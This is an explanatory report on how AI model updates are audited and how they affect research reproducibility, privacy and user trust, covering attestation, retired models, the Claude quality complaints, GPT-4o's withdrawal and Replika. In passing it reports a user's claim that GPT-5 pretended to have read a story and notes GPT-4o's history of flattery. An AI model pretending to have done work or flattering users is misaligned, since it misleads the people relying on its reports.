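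The auditor is more likely to notice the switch if the company also logged the answers. The auditor can then run A on the same prompts and check how likely A was to choose each word. If A's first choice matches 98% of the words in answers known to come from A, but only 85% of those in a batch of logged answers, another model or configuration probably wrote some of that batch. A dishonest company could store answers from A while sending users answers from B. The logs would not reveal this, but copies that users had saved would. Statistical monitoring from outside could also catch the switch if it happened to sample the busy hours.

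Hardware attestation addresses the problem more directly, by having the chip report what it has loaded. It works roughly like this:

1. The customer's software sends the server a random number.
2. The chip calculates hashes of the program and weights in a protected part of its memory.
3. It signs those hashes and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

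The random number prevents the server from replaying an old report. If the customer then encrypts each request so that only the protected program can read it, the answer must come from that program. The weights stay secret because the customer sees only their hash.

Attestation covers only what the chip measures. If the program fetches its system prompt from another server after starting, the prompt can change without affecting the report, unless the program also hashes the prompt and signs the hash along with each answer. The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody independent has to inspect the program, since a hash of unknown software proves little. An attacker with physical access to the server may be able to defeat the chip's protection. A large model runs on many chips at once, and all of them must take part in the attestation.

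| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog | What the provider announced, and when | Changes that it left out |
| Published prompt | What text the provider released | Whether the service used that text and no other |
| Retained weights | How those weights behave when someone runs them | Whether users' answers came from them |
| Hash | That two files are identical | Whether the provider ran either file |
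| Public log | That an entry existed by a certain time and has not changed since | Whether the entry was true |
| Hardware attestation | Which program and weights a particular chip loaded | Anything the chip did not measure, and faults in the chip |

Frequent updates would not overload such a system, since a developer that makes a checkpoint every five hours would add about 56 kilobytes of hashes a year. Inspecting software is slower, so a provider that also rewrites its serving program every day would be much harder to audit by attestation than one that changes only the weights.

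### Studies that nobody can repeat

Scientists have a similar problem when a model they used is withdrawn. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, used GPT-4o to identify the models named in the abstracts of biomedical papers published since 2022. They matched the 50 most common models to their retirement dates, which gave them 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42% of mentions, the developer had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Half of the models that were retired or scheduled for retirement lasted less than about 18 months after the paper's publication.

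Peer review takes up much of the time that a model is available. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. A third of the 172 papers that used it came out after it was retired, so their readers could not repeat the work on the original model.

Wolfrath and colleagues counted retirement dates and did not try to repeat any experiments. They also read only abstracts, so some papers may give an exact version in the full text. But they left out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", whose experiments are even harder to repeat, and they could not count silent updates to models that remained available.

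Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat experiments in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*. They examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 came with code and data that looked complete. Only five of those could be run. None of the five fully reproduced the original results, and two did so partly.

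In one of the three studies, the original researchers reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages, but they did not specify a snapshot. Angermeir and colleagues chose gpt-4-0613, ran the experiment 15 times and never got above 56%. The gap may be due to a different snapshot or to the software that ran the translated programs, which they had to rebuild. Most of another study depended on code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so nobody outside the company could repeat that part.

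Withdrawn models affected at least four of the 18 studies. Missing files and unspecified versions of ordinary software were more common, affecting six studies each. Keeping the models available would therefore not have been enough to fix most of these studies. Audits face the same problem, since old weights are of limited use without the serving software that ran them.

Raw outputs can preserve part of a result after the model is gone. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of eight model variants tested for the study were withdrawn on July 15, 2026, a month after the measurements. Some models had failed during the original study, and the researchers could no longer determine whether the model, the provider, a time limit or their own software was at fault. But they had saved 293 raw outputs and could repeat several of their analyses from those. They write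 that half of the paper would have been "unfalsifiable" if they had kept only summary tables.

Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require exact version names. For work that must remain repeatable for a long time, they recommend open-weight models, with the weights archived alongside the paper. Researchers who need a closed model can't archive the weights themselves, so they depend on the developer to keep the model.

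### What it costs to keep the evidence

Storage is the smallest cost. If a configuration record takes 100 bytes and a service gives a billion answers a day, a year of records fills about 37 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes 2 terabytes, so 17 versions a year would take 34 terabytes. A billion conversations a day, at 4,000 bytes each, would take far more space, nearly 1,500 terabytes a year. A company that can afford to train and run such a model can afford all of this, though backups would multiply the totals.

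Retained weights are a security risk, because a thief who copies them gets a working model and can train away its safeguards. Every archived version is another copy to protect. Companies can reduce the risk by encrypting old weights, storing them offline and requiring two people to unlock them. Auditors don't need a copy, since they can send prompts to a machine the developer controls and use attestation to confirm which weights it loaded. The developer would still have to keep suitable hardware and staff who know how to run the old software.

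Keeping conversations intrudes on privacy the most, as a copyright case against OpenAI has shown. In January 2025, The New York Times and other publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its ChatGPT logs so that they could search the output for their articles. The judge refused to order wholesale preservation but asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI was reluctant, according to *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025). That order, issued on May 13, required the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

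In June, OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and overrode their choices about their own data. The obligation had ended by October, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2025) reports that the court later ordered OpenAI to disclose 20 million anonymized logs. Removing account names helps, but people often type their own names, illnesses and workplaces into a chat, so anonymized logs can still identify them.

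OpenAI's objection is much weaker for configuration records, which need not contain anything the user wrote. A provider could keep those records for years and still delete conversations when users ask. Keeping them would still pose some privacy risk, because times and experiment groups can reveal a person's habits if they remain linked to an account.

A signed receipt could link a conversation to a configuration without requiring the provider to store the conversation. With each answer, the provider would send the user a digitally signed record of the exchange's hash, the configuration's identifier and the time. A user who saved both the exchange and the receipt could prove which configuration the provider had recorded, and the provider could not change its account afterwards. The receipt would show that the record was true only if the provider also used attestation, and it would be useless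 to someone who had deleted the conversation.

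## How updates affect users' trust

Few chatbot users will ever check a signed receipt. They decide how much to rely on a chatbot from their experience of its answers, and an update can make that experience a poor guide.

Updates can damage trust in three ways. A tool may no longer behave as its users expect. This is most likely with rolling updates, because the name stays the same and people have no reason to check the tool again. Users may also suspect the developer of changing things without telling them, and silent updates justify that suspicion. Finally, people may lose a conversational partner they were attached to, which happens mainly when a developer withdraws an old version, even if it does so openly.

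### How a more accurate tool can give worse results

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses software that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will have to return to the hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that its predictions for elderly patients are reliable. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting the predictions for those patients, although they are now the least reliable. The paper uses this example to introduce an experiment that tested the problem with people.

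They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI named Marvin judged whether objects were defective. The right answers were random, so players could not learn to do the job themselves. They could only learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on every blue square. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead have the game compute the right answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its answers would on average earn:

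0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents

After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the update added no new errors. If Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These players did better than before. For others, Marvin began to misjudge objects it had previously got right, and these players did worse than those whose Marvin had never been updated.

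The payoffs help explain why. A player who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong accepts its answer on 80% of objects and earns 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new version is wrong on 15% of objects, and two-thirds of those errors are new. A player who follows the old rule now accepts wrong answers on 10% of objects:

0.7 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 1.2 cents

A player who learns the new pattern perfectly can earn 3.4 cents per object. The player therefore loses 2 cents per object until they adapt to the update and gains only 0.2 cents per object afterwards, so they need to judge ten objects by the new rule to make up for each one judged by the old rule. If the developer updates the model again before the player has recovered the loss, the player may never make a net gain.

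The game was artificial. Its penalty for errors was four times the reward, and a real doctor would notice some mistakes without help. The game shows how an improvement can do harm, but not how often that happens in practice.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible ordinary retraining is with what users have learned. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, so it falls as negative flips increase. They trained a simple model to predict hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Its accuracy measure rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, and the initial gains came with little loss of accuracy.

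*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted this penalty to individual users. One of its methods improved the balance between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for one group in the data but made it 21% worse for another. These tests used datasets rather than people, so they don't show whether personalized updates would help a real team.

### What users suspected about Claude

By mid-April 2026, many of Claude's heaviest users believed it had gotten worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports complaints that it ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes. Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened the model to save it. The company had recently suffered outages and tightened usage limits at busy times, which made the suspicion plausible. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, and a company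 spokesperson answered some of the complaints in public. Anthropic published its findings on April 23.

| What users alleged | What the company said by mid-April | What it confirmed on April 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code had become worse at complex work | It had lowered the default reasoning effort because users said Claude used too many tokens | Three separate faults had made it worse, none of them in the weights |
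| Claude was reasoning less | Reasoning had not been reduced, but users could no longer see all of it | Default effort had been lower, and a bug had deleted older reasoning |
| The company had hidden the changes | A pop-up and the changelog had mentioned the lower effort | The account mentions no announcement of the other two changes |
| The company had weakened Claude to save computing power | It does not degrade its models to meet demand | Nothing that supports the allegation |

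The users were right that quality had fallen, but the evidence doesn't support their most serious accusation. Anthropic's early replies were incomplete. The company had fixed the reasoning bug on April 10, four days before Nolan's article appeared, but none of the replies she reports mentions it.

Disclosing the lower default effort setting did not address complaints from users who had already ruled it out as the cause. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained that Claude was sloppy even with effort set to the maximum, so it was reasonable to suspect another cause. Users' experiences also varied widely. Willison often left sessions idle long enough to trigger the reasoning bug, and had 11 such sessions open when he wrote about it. Someone who finished each task in one sitting could have noticed nothing wrong.

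Part of the dispute remains unresolved. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, said the change in Claude's behavior began in late February, but the earliest of the three confirmed faults began on March 4. In early February, Anthropic had started letting Opus 4.6 adjust how much it reasons. This may explain some of the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Why false suspicions are hard to refute

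Some users will see more failures than usual in a given week even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model fails 10% of tasks and each user gives it 20 tasks a week. By chance alone, about 4% of users will see at least five failures instead of the average two, or about 43,000 people in a service with a million users. If a few hundred of them post about it on the same day, their posts could look like proof of a hidden change.

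A user who checks the release notes and finds nothing learns very little if the developer often leaves changes out. Say the user initially thinks it equally likely that the service has changed and that it hasn't. If the developer announces 95% of its changes, the chance of an unannounced one is:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 1) ≈ 5%

If the developer announces only half of its changes, the chance is 33%. Even a true denial is therefore less convincing from a company that has made silent updates before. In Anthropic's case, users had also just seen one set of complaints confirmed, which gave them a reason to believe the next set.

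Users could better judge whether an AI service had changed if they had a complete, dated list of configurations and a pinned snapshot to test. If the snapshot performed as it always had on the same tasks, a user could rule out a change in that service. Pinning the model would not show whether a chat app or coding tool had changed, because its prompt and other software can change separately.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

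OpenAI announced GPT-5 when it made the model ChatGPT's default on August 7, 2025, but it removed GPT-4o for most users at the same time. It had reversed that decision by August 11, according to ISPR's *OpenAI brings back ChatGPT 4o after users miss parasocial relationship with it* (2025). The Guardian quoted Sam Altman as saying that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for work "was a mistake". OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, according to *Abrupt Termination*, an essay by a clinician, although it still sold a version through its API in July.

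Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described its role in the user's work, and 6% did both. One user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A user who thinks this way can't keep the companion by moving the saved conversations to a newer model.

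Lai also found that 31% of the 72 posts explicitly complaining about losing the choice of model used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of other posts. The complaints were not significantly more likely to express grief. The whole difference in rights language came from 31 posts with words such as "forced", and people who write that way may be more inclined to talk about rights in any dispute. The figures therefore fit Lai's view that losing the choice turned private disappointment into protest, but they don't prove it.

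The reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and wanted the earlier model back. Other complaints were about performance. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a Reddit user who had relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction says GPT-5 pretended to have read a story.

### Replika's update

The best evidence on attachment comes from Replika, a companion app that many users treat as a romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay worldwide without telling users. Companions that had previously replied affectionately began changing the subject. On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February restore the earlier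 version.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) combines surveys, Reddit posts and experiments. In one survey, 101 users reported feeling closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a family member. In another, 120 users rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn various losses. Ratings averaged 64 for Replika, 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. Both surveys recruited through Replika's online communities, so they probably overrepresent devoted users.

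The researchers then compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day. This partly reflects a fourfold increase in posting, but the share of negative posts also rose, from about 25% to 38%. There was no similar change in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

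To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejecting, and others read that it had stayed the same. Half of each group also read that they could return to the earlier version. The table gives their average mourning scores out of 100.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
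|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning scores by less than a quarter when the companion had become cold, but nearly doubled them when nothing had changed. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made people wonder whether the update had changed something.

An update can also upset people by making a companion more capable. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed and 21 when the companion understood language better. It averaged 40 when the companion could talk with thousands of other people and be in love with hundreds of them, even though participants agreed this version was technically superior.

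### Announced withdrawals still cause grief

Users might have reacted less strongly to Replika's update if they had been warned. Two later cases suggest that warnings have limits. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it would withdraw three Claude 3 models and shut off access two months later. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, people in San Francisco still held a funeral for Claude 3. The funeral was partly a performance, but Platformer saw it as a preview of the much larger reaction to GPT-5.

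On July 15, 2026, at least two large platforms in China removed companions that users had created. New rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect that day. One user interviewed in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer") (姜, 2026) saw the notice on July 3. The platform let people export conversations, but she could not move hers because another user had designed the character. A restaurant owner knew the date but still lost her companion in the middle of a conversation about dinner. Others refused to transfer their data because they thought the result would not be the same companion. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that some users felt an "emotional void".

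In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) suggests that people may judge whether a changed system is still "the same" by the few features that matter most in their relationship with it, such as its voice, manner or shared memories, rather than by how much has changed overall. If so, a developer could preserve nearly everything and still lose the one feature a user cared about. Nobody has tested the full theory yet.

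### Complaints, trust and whether trust is deserved

Online complaints show that a reaction exists, but not how common it is. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. People also write for an audience, and those who liked GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Reddit posts about Replika have the same weakness, and they also miss people who stopped using the product without posting about it.

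Bansal and colleagues measured trust through behavior, because each decision to accept Marvin's answer cost or earned money. De Freitas and colleagues instead measured how much people expected to mourn after an imagined update, which is neither trust nor actual grief. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey conducted soon after the real Replika update, in which people who saw their companion as a different being reported more mourning and worse mental health. But *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, cautions that the available evidence does not establish dependence on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

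A developer could measure trust in a deployed model by tracking how often people check its answers, override them or take important tasks elsewhere, before and after an update. Even those figures can be hard to interpret. For example, most Claude Code users kept the lower effort setting, which could mean they were satisfied with it or never looked at it.

Users may trust a model more or less than they should. In the Marvin game, players lost money because they trusted the new version too much, and sudden suspicion of it would have helped them. GPT-4o had a history of flattery, so users' warmth toward it was poor evidence that it was good for them. Their descriptions of its successors may also be inaccurate. Many called the newer models cold or robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim and found that empathy was not what had changed. A developer that tries only to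 keep trust high may preserve the behavior that makes people trust the model too much.

### What notice and choice cost

Advance notice is the easiest remedy. A few days' warning that the Soulmate companion app would close gave its users a chance to say goodbye, according to Scientific American. Notice also gives businesses time to test a replacement. The main drawback is that people keep using a faulty model until the notice period ends. Delaying a change of tone by a month may do little harm, but OpenAI could not reasonably have waited a month to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update.

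Changelogs can reduce suspicion, but only if they are complete and people see them. Anthropic had listed the lower effort setting, and many users still felt that it had not told them. For people who use a model as a tool, the most useful entry would list what got worse, such as "less reliable for patients over 75". To write it, the developer has to test each area separately and then publish a result that may embarrass it. An entry about weakened safeguards could also help attackers. The higher mourning scores for an unchanged companion suggest that a vague notice can create worry, so a developer should be specific about what has stayed the same.

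An overlap period, in which both versions remain available, works better for tools than for companions. A doctor could run both versions on the same patients and learn the new one's pattern of errors before relying on it. For someone attached to GPT-4o, the overlap postponed the loss by about six months, and the model's retirement brought a new wave of protest. The overlap did let people prepare, though, and restoring access mattered to some. One Reddit user wrote that being able to return to older models made the world feel "semi-acceptable again".

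*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed how users' relationships with chatbots end, although safety measures and shutdowns keep ending them. The paper proposes interfaces for these endings, but *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum, notes that nobody has tested them with users. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Each would require the company to keep intimate conversations for longer, which is a privacy risk.

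Letting people stay on an old version indefinitely would cost the most, because the developer would have to keep running it, repair its software and test it against newly discovered attacks. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users stayed on an unsafe model, nine million people would be using it. Because they would choose the model themselves, those who stay on a flattering one may be the people most vulnerable to flattery, and those who want to misuse a model would choose the one with the weakest safeguards. A pinned snapshot for software testing carries less of this risk than a companion in a consumer app, because the developer can limit who uses it and for what.

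Adding newer safety filters to the old model would reduce the danger, but it could also make users suspicious again if they could not see when a filter was active, as with OpenAI's rerouting of emotional conversations in 2025. A safer compromise is to keep the old model available alongside the new one until a published date, make the filters visible, and state what would end the overlap early, such as evidence that the old model encourages self-harm. Companies would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and some of the users they were trying to protect would see the withdrawal itself as harmful.
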